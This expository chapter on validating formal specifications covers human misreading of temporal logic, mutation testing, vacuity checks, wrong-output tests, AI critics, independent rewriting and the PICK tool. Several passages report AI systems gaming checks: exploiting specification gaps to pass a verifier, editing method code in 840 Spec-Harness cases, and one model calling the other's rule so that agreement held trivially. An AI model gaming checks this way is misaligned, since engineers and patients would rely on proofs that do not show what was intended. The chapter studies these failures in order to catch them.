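Human review is the obvious safeguard against errors that a proof cannot reveal. In the Level 5 approach of Dalrymple and colleagues, people audit every part of a specification that AI systems have written. This assumes that people can tell what a formula allows by reading it.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found little evidence for that assumption. The researchers collected 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic specifications as interpretable by humans, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors. They therefore ran an experiment with 62 adults. Most had little or no background in formal methods, but the researchers also recruited from research groups in the field.

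The participants judged specifications for a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who do not move. The specifications were in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that can also express numerical quantities and time limits. Each participant saw 30 of 60 cases, which consisted of a starting position and a specification for blue's plans. For each case, they chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, some plans that meet it lose, or no plan can meet it.

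Participants got an average of 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, meaning that every plan that met them won. Someone who answered "valid" every time would therefore have scored about 50 per cent.

The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English translations or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English version, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole explanation. The specifications' complexity made no significant difference either, though all of them were short. In Foy (2023), *The Illusion of Understanding*, a news article from the laboratory, Siu describes them as "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

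Familiarity with formal methods had a weak but statistically significant correlation with score (0.28). The 13 participants who counted as familiar had widely varying scores. They were also very confident in their answers, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

Participants recognised valid specifications more than half the time, but they usually misjudged specifications that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. To judge a specification correctly, a reader has to consider every plan that meets it, including plans no sensible player would choose. If this explanation is right, people are especially likely to miss errors that make a specification too permissive, which verification also misses.

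Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures directly to engineers at work. The task was new to all the participants, and even experts in formal methods rarely check specifications by hand. Wrong answers also cost participants only a small bonus, whereas a professional might lose a job. But the researchers found a similar bias when they reanalysed the data from *Little Tricky Logic*, whose participants knew LTL and had the easier task of checking one trace at a time. Those participants were more accurate overall, but they had more trouble with traces that violated the formula than with traces that satisfied it. One of the researchers' proposals is to have people choose between several specifications instead of approving or rejecting one.

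### Search finds the gaps

A gap in a specification may do no harm if the people who write the program understand the intent. IronFleet's developers made their program discard duplicate requests even though the specification did not require it. An AI system trained only to pass the verifier would not be rewarded for including this feature.

Even a random search can find this gap. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables randomly chosen parts of a program, such as a condition or a whole statement, and then runs the verifier again. They applied it to three functions in IronFleet. To produce a version that no longer discarded duplicates but still passed verification, the tool needed an average of 18 attempts for the first function, 377 for the second and 8,015 for the third. The researchers had to choose the functions, but the tool used no information about the program's purpose.

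The more solutions a system tries, the more likely it is to find a gap in the specification. Suppose one in a thousand of the solutions it tries meets the specification in an unintended way. With 100 independent attempts, it has about a 10 per cent chance of finding such a solution, and with 10,000 it is almost certain to. It may find one sooner if it favours solutions that are short or need little computation, since returning an empty list takes less work than sorting. Goodhart's law applies here, because the formula is a measure that has become a target.

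Something similar happened in November 2025, when Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved number 124 on a website that collects problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was in Lean, a proof assistant like Rocq. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether the result was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was correct.

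Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, then explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. The original, from a 1996 paper with three co-authors, is harder, and Aristotle's proof does not appear to settle it. Aristotle had proved an easier version, which Erdős published in two problem collections in 1997 and which Bloom compared in difficulty to a competition problem. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao traced the difference to a key hypothesis that Erdős had omitted from the easier version. Without it, the problem follows from a known result, but according to Tao nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found a proof within hours.

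Bloom confirmed that the Lean statement correctly expressed a question Erdős had asked. If there was a mistake, it was in the English text, and comparing the formula with the 1997 collections would not have exposed it. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the problem but called this pure speculation. Another participant in the discussion, Joseph Myers, pointed out that when a literal statement turns out to be much easier than intended, mathematicians can reformulate it to rule out the easy argument. Discovering such a mistake late does little harm in mathematics, but engineers may already have put an AI system into use relying on the proof.

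### Errors in the checker

Aristotle's proof was correct, but the statement it proved may not have been the intended one. In a checker error, by contrast, the software accepts something that is not a proof. Fonseca and colleagues found such an error in IronFleet's build tool. If the prover crashed, the tool could report any program as verified, even one that asserted something false. The tool read the line that gave the number of errors and stopped before the line that reported the crash.

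In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The "disproof" relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof. The developers released a fix one hour after they received the bug report, according to excerpts from a postmortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, that skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

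Running several checkers reduces this risk. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in different programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. A malicious proof can still exploit separate bugs in two checkers at once, according to Lean's release notes. But more checkers don't help if the specification is wrong, because they all check the proof against the same statement. If the specification requires only that a program's output be in order, every checker will accept a valid proof that a program returning an empty list meets it.

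### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, except the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6, …, has real part 1/2. The function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet.

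A day later, the communities behind Lean and its main library of formal mathematics, Mathlib, announced that they had certified "both the statement and the proof", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These are separate claims that need separate evidence.

The communities ran several independent checkers on the proof. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. That guarantee also has a specification, which has to define what a correct proof is. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all the files and confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof does not assume the hypothesis, or some other unproved claim, as an extra axiom.

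The reviewers used two independent comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly what Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis states, and not an easier rewording, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Sutherland also examined whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a useful test of the definition, because a statement weaker than the real hypothesis should not be enough to prove them.

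A small change to the formal statement could have made the proof worthless. The usual formula for the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, works only when the real part of s is greater than 1, and the function has no zeros there. A statement restricted to that region would have been vacuously true, and every checker would have accepted a short proof of it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* claims that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. That reasonably describes the risk of an invalid step, but it leaves out the risk that the formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis.

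A mathematician who reviews a traditional proof reads the argument and may notice if it addresses the wrong question. With a proof of 17 million lines, people leave the argument to the checkers and concentrate on the statement and the definitions it uses. These are far shorter, but reviewers now have to rely on them to tell whether the proof addresses the right question. Acceptance by mathematicians may also take longer than the technical checks. On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules for the prize require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

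The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is unusually easy to check in this way because mathematicians have worked with it since 1859, they know many equivalent forms, and Mathlib already had a definition. Most software has no comparable body of earlier work to check against. Metz, in the New York Times, describes companies that hope to use AI and Lean to verify ordinary software in hours or days instead of years. He notes that someone must first write down how each program should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

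Suppose an AI system produced a million-line proof that a drug pump's controller gives no dose without a fresh approval. The hospital's engineers could leave the proof to a proof checker, but they would still have to read the specification's definition of "approve". If it meant only that somebody had pressed the green button, the proof would hold even if patients approved their own doses.

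## Can machines find the faults in a proposed specification?

Verification does not reveal when a specification is too permissive. Engineers can test for this by submitting a program or an output they know is wrong and checking whether the specification rejects it. Computers can generate thousands of such cases. An AI system can also critique the specification or write its own version for comparison.

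### Changing the program

Mutation testing began as a way to judge software tests. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small change such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and runs the tests on each. A mutant that fails a test has been "killed", but if a mutant passes them all, the tests may be missing something. The same method works on a specification, except that a verifier checks each mutant against the specification instead of running tests. If a mutant behaves differently from the original program and still verifies, the specification may be too permissive.

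Suppose the drug pump's controller has a line that limits each dose to 5 milligrams, but the specification requires only a fresh approval for each dose. A mutant without that line still verifies, which shows that the specification is missing a dose limit. If the programmers had also forgotten the limit, there would be no such line to remove, and this test would miss the gap.

In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) applied the method to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They collected 147 kinds of change from mutation tools for other languages and reduced them to 30 distinct ones that suit Dafny. They added ten more, such as swapping two arguments in a function call, after studying 1,475 likely bug fixes in public Dafny projects.

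In one of their examples, a program returns the elements that two lists share. The specification requires every element of the result to be in both lists, but it does not require the result to include every shared element. One mutant lacks the lines that add elements to the result, so it always returns an empty list, but it still verifies. The main repair is to replace "implies" with "if and only if" in one clause.

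The researchers ran the tool on 794 programs and obtained 118,458 mutants. On average, a program's specifications killed 82 per cent of its mutants, excluding those that were invalid or timed out. In total, 30,459 mutants survived, 11,035 of them in methods with a postcondition.

Many survivors are harmless, because some changes make no difference to what a program does. If a loop counts up from zero one step at a time, it stops at the same point whether its condition is i < n or i ≠ n. No tool can recognise all of these equivalent mutants, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike. Amaral and colleagues therefore examined 284 survivors by hand, from 24 randomly chosen files. They found that 157 were equivalent, 77 pointed to real weaknesses in a total of five specifications, and 50 remained unclear. This took one person eight hours, so checking all 11,035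 survivors at that rate would take about 310 hours. The researchers expect engineers to run the tool on small pieces of new code, which would leave few survivors to check.

Language models had written four of the five programs with weak specifications, and earlier researchers had already noticed the weakness in three of those four. The fifth program inserts a value into a search tree, a structure that keeps values in order. Its specification requires the result to be a valid tree but doesn't require it to contain the new value, so a method that did nothing would pass.

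A tool can also mutate the specification. IronSpec, which Amaral and colleagues describe as the closest earlier work, makes a specification stricter and checks whether the program still verifies. If it does, the program guarantees more than the original specification required. IronSpec found two faults this way in 14 methods.

### Checking for vacuity

If a precondition contradicts itself, every mutant survives, but other checks can find the contradiction with less computation. A solver can check whether any input meets the precondition. For a rule of the form "whenever p, then q", a model checker can search for a reachable step at which p is true. The pump rule G((approve ∧ dose) → record) fails this test because an approval and a dose never occur in the same step. Another check replaces part of the formula with false. If G((approve ∧ dose) → false) also holds for the controller, the part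 about the record makes no difference. These checks require the formula and the world model, but no knowledge of the intent.

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) found many specifications that would fail such checks. It studied specifications for Java methods that six language models and two older tools had generated in the Java Modeling Language (JML), a notation for preconditions and postconditions. One of the older tools, Houdini, builds a large set of candidate clauses from templates and removes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier accepted Houdini's specifications for 94.2 per cent of the methods in one benchmark, compared with 68.3 per cent for the best combination of model and prompt. However, the verifier treats preconditions as assumptions and never refutes them, so contradictory preconditions stay in the specification. In 90.7 per cent of Houdini's verified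 specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input.

The language models' output had simpler defects. Of the 14,936 verified specifications in the study, 3,395 had no postcondition, and 1,888 of those contained no JML at all. In another 840, the model had changed the code, usually the body of the method, so the verifier had checked a different program. A simple script can detect both problems, but a count of successful verifications includes these cases.

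### Deliberately wrong outputs

One of Misu and colleagues' examples is changeCase, a method that turns a lower-case letter into its capital and a capital into its lower-case letter. It returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote this specification for it:

- Precondition: the input c lies between "A" and "z" in the computer's character order.
- Postcondition: if c is a lower-case letter, the result lies between "A" and "Z".

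The postcondition is too weak because it allows the method to turn "b" into "Q" and does not cover capitals. The precondition is too narrow because it excludes characters such as "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly. The verifier accepts the specification because the method meets the postcondition for every input the precondition admits. It also accepts an empty specification, whose postcondition is "true", because no result can violate "true".

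FormalBench, an earlier benchmark, uses mutation testing to score a specification by the share of the program's mutants that fail verification. Of the changeCase method's 33 mutants, 12 fail with the faulty specification (a score of 0.36), 3 with the empty one (0.09) and 31 with an exact one (0.94). The ranking is right, but the scores are hard to interpret. The empty specification scores above zero only because the verifier cannot prove that certain values in the mutated code stay within range, so verification fails under any specification. The exact specification cannot score 1 because two mutants behave exactly like the original.

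The score also does not show what to repair. The faulty specification needs a stronger postcondition and a weaker precondition. Removing the precondition fixes one of these two faults, but the score rises only from 0.36 to 0.39, and even that gain comes from another failed range check. If an attempted repair makes the postcondition wrong, the original program no longer verifies and the score is undefined.

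Spec-Harness, a tool by Misu and colleagues, tests a specification without using the program's code. It replaces the method's body with a fixed input and output, then has the verifier try to prove that the specification accepts the pair or that it rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the pair does not count. The tool reports four scores: the share of correct outputs that the specification accepts, the share of wrong outputs it rejects, the share of valid inputs the precondition admits, and the share of invalid inputs it excludes. An input is invalid if the method fails on it.

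A few invented tests show how this helps with changeCase.

| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | Does the faulty specification reject the wrong output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | B | b | Yes |
| b | B | C | No, because C is also a capital |
| B | b | B | No, because the postcondition ignores capitals |
| + | + | , | No, because the precondition excludes + |

The specification accepts all the correct outputs but rejects only one of the four wrong ones, so the postcondition is too weak. The precondition admits only two of the three valid inputs, so it is too narrow. Removing the precondition raises the score for valid inputs to three out of three but leaves the score for wrong outputs at one out of four. The engineer can then see that the precondition problem is fixed and the postcondition still needs to be repaired.

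Only 35.6 per cent of the verified specifications in the study scored at least 0.75 on both correct and wrong outputs. To check the scores, two doctoral students rated 100 of the specifications without seeing them. Spec-Harness's verdict matched the students' for 67. FormalBench's score was defined for only 55 of the 100, but on those it correlated more closely with the students' ratings of completeness (0.72) than Spec-Harness's score for wrong outputs did (0.45). However, the postcondition had rejected only 27 per cent of the mutants that FormalBench counted as caught. The rest had run out of time or failed for other reasons. FormalBench's single score therefore seems better for ranking specifications, and Spec-Harness's separate scores for repairing them.

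Misu and colleagues then let coding agents use the four scores while writing specifications. They measured the share of tasks on which an agent produced a verified specification that scored at least 0.75 on both output scores, using tests the agent had not seen. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, this share rose from 60 to 75 per cent on one benchmark and from 25 to 41 per cent on another. For Anthropic's Claude Code, it rose from 52 to 62 per cent and from 23 to 28 per cent, though the last gain could be due to chance. Claude Code also verified fewer specifications when it had the scores, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove and each agent had only ten tool calls per task.

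### From test to training reward

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses wrong outputs to train a model by reinforcement learning. The model writes several drafts, a program scores them, and training makes drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on verification, training does not favor precise specifications over weak ones.

One of their examples is a Dafny method that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 it returns 5. A language model proposes wrong answers that a careless specification might allow: 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. A fourth test gives 99 as the answer for the empty list. Suppose one draft of the specification covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. It rejects 3 but accepts the other three. A second draft also requires the result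 to be in the list if the list is not empty, so it rejects all the wrong answers except 99.

The reward has four parts, and a draft must pass each stage to reach the next:

- 0.05 if the output contains a readable program
- 0.15 if the program compiles
- 0.30 if it verifies
- 0.50 × (wrong outputs rejected ÷ wrong outputs tested)

If both drafts verify, the first scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.625 and the second scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.875. The difference steers the model towards the more precise draft. A draft scores zero if it changes the program, assumes what it should prove, or contains a trivial clause such as a postcondition of "true".

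Huang and colleagues took four small models that other researchers had already adapted to Dafny and trained them further on 4,663 programs. They then tested them on 232 longer programs from a different source. With eight attempts per program, the largest model (7 billion parameters) produced a specification that verified for 16.8 per cent of the programs, up from 11.2 per cent before the further training. The share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 21.4 to 27.0 per cent, so most were still accepted. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1 rejected slightly fewer wrong outputs (26.3 per cent), but its specifications verified more often (22.8 per cent).

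The verification stage was essential. When the researchers removed it from the reward for a smaller model, the share of wrong outputs rejected on a single attempt rose from 22 to 29 per cent, but the drafts verified less often than before any training. A higher rejection rate alone does not show that a specification is better, because one that rejects nearly everything also rejects wrong outputs.

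One case also shows a risk in using existing specifications as the standard. A method called findItem reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The specification in the original dataset required the item to be in the list if the method reported "found", but set no requirement for "not found". It rejected only two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained with a reward based on such reference specifications wrote a draft that rejected five, and the model that Huang and colleagues trained wrote one that rejected all eight.

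### When the program is the standard

Spec-Harness and SpecRL run the program to get the outputs they treat as correct, so a specification with a perfect score can still contain the program's bugs, just as a draft written from code can. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not infer intent that is missing from the code.

A specification can also fit the program too tightly. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that must return any position at which a value occurs in a list. The program happens to return the first. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that requires the first position, and the program verified against it. This postcondition is too strict, because it would reject a different program that correctly returns a later position. Wrong-output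 tests based on the original program would credit the postcondition for rejecting later positions, because that program never returns them.

Faria and colleagues avoid this with tests that people write from the intent. In Dafny, the verifier can check a test using only the method's specification, not its code. For the list 3, 2, 1, 3, one test asserts that a search for 3 returns position 0 or 3, counting from zero. The specification must be strong enough for the verifier to prove this. Another test asserts that the search returns position 0, and the researchers mark it as one that should fail. If the verifier can prove that as well, the specification guarantees more than the intent requires.

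Two models working together produced specifications that verified and passed the ordinary tests for 108 of 110 programs. When the researchers compared specifications for all 110 programs with experts' versions, 106 were equivalent. Of the other four, one had an overly strict postcondition and three lacked a precondition that the description called for. When given additional tests that should fail, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four. These are good results, but the programs were short, their behaviour was well understood, and somebody had already worked out what to test.

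### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that reads a proposed specification, usually with a description of the intent, and looks for faults. It doesn't need a program or test data, and it can notice when the specification omits a whole subject. But it can also object to things that are correct, or miss an error that it shares with the specification's author.

A critic may also reject a faulty specification for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of correct and flawed solutions for testing critics in fields such as medicine, mathematics and programming. The collection does not cover formal specifications, but it usefully gives critics separate scores for saying correctly whether a solution is flawed and for naming the error that an expert found. One part of the collection consists of arguments that reach the right verdict on a program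 without identifying what is wrong with it.

A critic that rejects a faulty specification for the wrong reason can lead an engineer to make the wrong repair. Candidate A for the pump is too loose because it requires no approval after the first. If a critic rejected A because it supposedly prevents the pump from giving urgent doses, the rejection would be correct, but an engineer who acted on that objection would loosen the specification instead of tightening it.

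Engineers can guard against this by asking the critic for a concrete case instead of a verdict. For candidate A, this could be the trace "approve, dose, dose". Software can confirm that A accepts the trace, so the only remaining question is whether the trace violates the intent. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 in a similar way to improve their tests. It read each specification with its test results and described wrong behaviour that might still go undetected. Their system then turned these descriptions into new tests and ran them, so a mistaken objection would use some computing time but would not change the specification.

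### Independent rewriting

A second model can also write its own version from the same description, and a solver or verifier can then compare the two. If the versions differ, at least one is wrong or the description is ambiguous. If they agree, that is evidence that both are right, but only to the extent that the two models worked independently.

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested this with descriptions of clinical trials, which state who may take part, often with numerical limits on age, weight or blood values. One model, the Specifier, turned the limits into a logical rule. Another, the Implementer, wrote a program to decide whether a patient qualifies. Dafny then tried to prove that the program and the rule always give the same answer.

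In a first version, both models received the same ready-made list of limits. The proof succeeded on the first attempt in 50 of 52 trials, and the rules passed every mutation test. This was no evidence that the rules were right, because the two models had no chance to disagree. Maji then had each model read the original text separately. The Implementer saw the names and types of the variables in the Specifier's rule, but not its limits. The table gives the results for 96 trials and omits a few in which a model's output was unusable.

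| Specifier | Implementer | Agreed | One model missed limits | Contradicted each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

Even two copies of the same model disagreed on about four trials in ten. Their agreement fell from 79 per cent for rules with one to three conditions to 15 per cent for rules with eight or more. The newest pair agreed less often than the two copies of GPT-4.1-mini, but this does not show that newer models are worse at the task. The Specifier was always told to read the text literally and the Implementer to work out its intended meaning, so some of the disagreement may come from those instructions. The experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the models.

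In one case, the Implementer, GPT-4.1-nano, passed the check without working out the rule. It had found no numerical limits in the text, so its program called the Specifier's rule and returned the answer, which made the proof that the two always agree trivial. Maji found this by searching the programs for the name of the rule, and removing the case lowered that pair's agreement from 14.3 to 13.2 per cent. A single case is little evidence of how often models do this, and the search would miss less direct copying.

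In another case, the two models agreed on a rule that no patient could satisfy, so agreement did not guarantee a sensible rule either. Maji had no correct answers to compare the rules with, so the study cannot show how many of the other agreed rules were wrong, or which model was right when the two disagreed.

### Making the second reading different

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reference outputs to measure how often agreement is wrong. It starts from a weakness of voting, where a model writes many drafts and the most common meaning wins. In one task, a program must return the largest position at which a list's value is lower than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 drafts by the model Qwen3.6-Flash, eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when such a position exists. Only five were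 correct, so the mistake won the vote.

To make repeated mistakes less likely, Dai and colleagues have the model write the specification in two artificial languages, both shorthand for the same logic. For each task, an algorithm builds the languages by cutting ten first drafts into fragments, in different places for each language, and making each fragment a word. In a simplified example, one language might have a single word for "the last position at which the list falls", while the other has separate words for "the list falls here" and "no later position does this". Both languages can express every first draft, but their formulas have different structures, so the model cannot reuse the structure of one in the other. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves that a draft in one language is equivalent to a draft in the other.

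The researchers judged the accepted specifications by whether they allowed the correct outputs and rejected the outputs of every faulty program. On a set of competition problems, 50 per cent of the specifications accepted from GPT-5.4 mini passed, compared with 26 per cent under voting. For Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning on, the figures were 64 and 58 per cent. The method beat voting in all six combinations of model and benchmark, but in one of them, translating drafts into English and back into logic did slightly better than the method.

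The method is more reliable, but it leaves many tasks unanswered. On the competition problems, it accepted a specification for only 9 per cent of the tasks, compared with 49 per cent for voting. Most of this difference is probably for the best. The first drafts included a correct specification for only 13 per cent of the tasks, so voting must have accepted wrong specifications for many of the others. For a safety specification, no answer is usually better than a wrong answer that looks reliable.

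Even so, between 31 and 56 per cent of the specifications the method accepted did not pass the tests, although some may only have reached the solver's time limit. Using two artificial languages reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. When two drafts in the ordinary language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25 per cent of the time on the easier benchmark and 10 per cent of the time on the competition problems. For drafts in different artificial languages, the figures were 22 and 6 per cent. Both artificial languages come from the same first drafts, and the same model writes in both.

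In one case, disagreement between drafts revealed a gap in the task description. The task was to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word, but the description did not cover what to do if the word to look for is empty. For an empty word, eight of ten drafts in one language gave "no", while all ten in the other gave "yes". The person who set the task would have to decide which is correct.

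### What shared errors do to the odds

A simple calculation shows why independence matters so much. Suppose a specification has 200 clauses and each is wrong with probability 2 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

The expected number of wrong clauses is four. Now suppose a critic catches 90 per cent of errors, whatever kind they are, and engineers repair every error it catches. The chance that a given clause is still wrong falls to 0.2 per cent, and the chance of at least one remaining error is

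1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 33%.

Finally, suppose that half of all errors are shared errors, which the critic never catches, and that it catches 90 per cent of the rest. A clause is then still wrong with probability 0.02 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1.1 per cent, and the chance of at least one remaining error is

1 − 0.989²⁰⁰ ≈ 89%.

Adding more critics of the same kind hardly helps. Even if they caught every error that is not shared, the chance that an error remains would still be 87 per cent. Even if only 8 per cent of errors are shared, a single critic misses at least one error about half the time, instead of a third of the time.

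Nobody has measured these quantities for safety specifications. Dai and colleagues measured a different quantity, how often two wrong drafts are wrong in the same way, and found rates of 6 to 25 per cent on short programming tasks. Their results show that the rate of shared errors is not close to zero, even when researchers try hard to reduce it. A critic from a different developer may share fewer errors with the author, but models that learned from similar text can still misread a sentence in the same way.

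False alarms make the critic less useful. If it also flags 10 per cent of the correct clauses, it flags about 23 clauses in the example, of which fewer than four are faulty. An engineer who has dismissed ten false alarms may check the remaining flags less carefully.

### What the tests need

All of these tests except the vacuity checks compare the specification with something outside it. Their results are only as good as that standard.

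| Test | What it needs | What happens if that is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation of the program | A correct program | The specification may repeat the program's bugs as requirements. |
| Wrong-output tests | Correct reference outputs | A correct specification gets a low score, and a wrong one can get a high score. |
| Critic or independent rewriting | An independent reading of the intent | Shared errors pass, and agreement makes them look more reliable. |
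| Vacuity check | Only the formula and the world model | A wrong world model can hide a vacuous rule or make a useful rule look vacuous. |

For a new safety property, there may be no correct program or reference outputs, and every available model may interpret the description the same way. Even then, software can find contradictions, rules that never apply and clauses that make no difference. It can also derive a specification's consequences. For the pump, candidate B implies that the number of doses never exceeds the number of approvals, and candidate A does not. An engineer who expected this consequence would discover the fault in A when the proof failed, but the engineer must already know that each dose needs its own approval.

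Software cannot find the missing dose limit this way. If only a doctor knows that requirement, someone has to ask the doctor, preferably about a concrete case such as an approved dose of ten times the normal amount.

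## How do cases on which two specifications disagree help people choose?

A doctor who cannot read temporal logic can still judge whether a drug pump should have given a particular dose. The third use of AI that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, generating cases on which two candidate specifications differ, relies on this kind of judgment. Software finds such a case, a person decides whether it should be allowed, and software removes the candidates that conflict with the decision. In the capture-the-flag experiment of Siu and colleagues, people often overlooked the losing plans that a formula allowed. A distinguishing case shows people such a plan, so they don't have to search for it.

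### Three traces for the pump

The intent for the pump was "every dose must be approved". Candidate A requires an approval only before the first dose, candidate B requires a fresh approval before every dose, and candidate C requires a dose after every approval. Three short traces distinguish the three candidates.

| Trace | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: approve, dose, dose | accepts | rejects | accepts |
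| 2: approve, then nothing | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 3: a dose with no approval | rejects | rejects | accepts |

Suppose the doctor rejects trace 1 because nobody approved the second dose. A and C both accept that trace, so neither matches the intent, and only B is left. The doctor has chosen between three formulas by judging one trace, without seeing any of the formulas. If the doctor had accepted trace 1, B would have been ruled out, and either of the other traces would then have separated A from C.

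Software finds trace 1 by searching for a trace that satisfies A ∧ ¬B, meaning one that A accepts and B rejects. A model checker searches for counterexamples in the same way, but with the controller in place of candidate A. B contains A as one of its clauses, so no trace satisfies B ∧ ¬A, and every case that separates these two candidates is one that A allows and B forbids.

A case can also raise a question that nobody has considered. B rejects the trace "approve, approve, dose, dose" because no approval comes between the two doses. The doctor may accept it, since there were two approvals and two doses. If the doctor also rejects trace 1, that rules out all three candidates. The hospital then learns, before anyone has spent time on a proof, that it needs a new specification, perhaps one that lets the pump save up approvals.

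### How PICK works

Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, describe a tool called PICK, which they built at Brown University and presented at the programming conference ECOOP in 2026. It works with LTL, with access-control policies (rules about who may do what to which file) and with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings, such as all valid dates. The method has five steps:

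1. The user describes the intent in ordinary language, and a language model writes several candidates, usually about four.
2. PICK groups candidates that have the same meaning and treats each group as one candidate. It keeps the different wordings so that the user can pick the most readable one at the end.
3. PICK takes two of the remaining candidates and generates a case that one accepts and the other rejects. It shows two cases side by side where it can, because psychologists have found that people notice more when they compare similar examples.
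4. The user accepts or rejects each case, or marks it "unsure". When the user accepts a case, every candidate that accepts it gets an upvote and every candidate that rejects it gets a downvote. When the user rejects a case, every candidate that accepts it gets a downvote and the others get nothing.
5. PICK eliminates a candidate after two downvotes. It stops when a single candidate is left with at least one upvote, or when no candidate is left.

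In step 4, a candidate gets no credit for rejecting what the user rejects. Otherwise, it could win just because the user disliked everything else. The table applies these rules to the pump, with upvotes before the slash and downvotes after it.

| The doctor's answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects "approve, dose, dose" | 0/1 | 0/0 | 0/1 |
| Accepts "approve, then nothing" | 1/1 | 1/0 | 0/2, eliminated |
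| Rejects "approve, dose, pause, dose" | 1/2, eliminated | 1/0 | 0/3 |

B wins after three answers rather than the one needed under the simpler rule, and the extra answers protect against mistaken ones. In early trials, Prasad and colleagues eliminated a candidate after a single downvote, which left many participants with no candidates. Raising the threshold to two downvotes reduced the share of such participants by an average of 27 per cent.

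If no candidate survives, the user may have misjudged a case, the model may not have produced a correct candidate, or the user's intent may be inconsistent. PICK shows all the earlier answers so the user can check them for mistakes. The user can also rewrite the description, and PICK then immediately applies the earlier answers to the new candidates. A user who had accepted the model's first draft would have had no warning of a problem.

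### What the formal language must allow

PICK works only with formal languages that have four properties:

- Negation: for any candidate B, the language can also express ¬B, which describes everything B rejects.
- Intersection: the language can combine A and ¬B in one formula.
- Decidable equality: an algorithm can always determine whether two candidates have the same meaning. Without this, PICK might search for ever for a difference that does not exist.
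- Sampling: software can produce concrete cases that satisfy a formula, preferably within seconds.

Regular expressions and LTL have all four properties. Access-control policies have them only if engineers limit the number of people and files, which does little harm because the policies treat most people with the same role alike.

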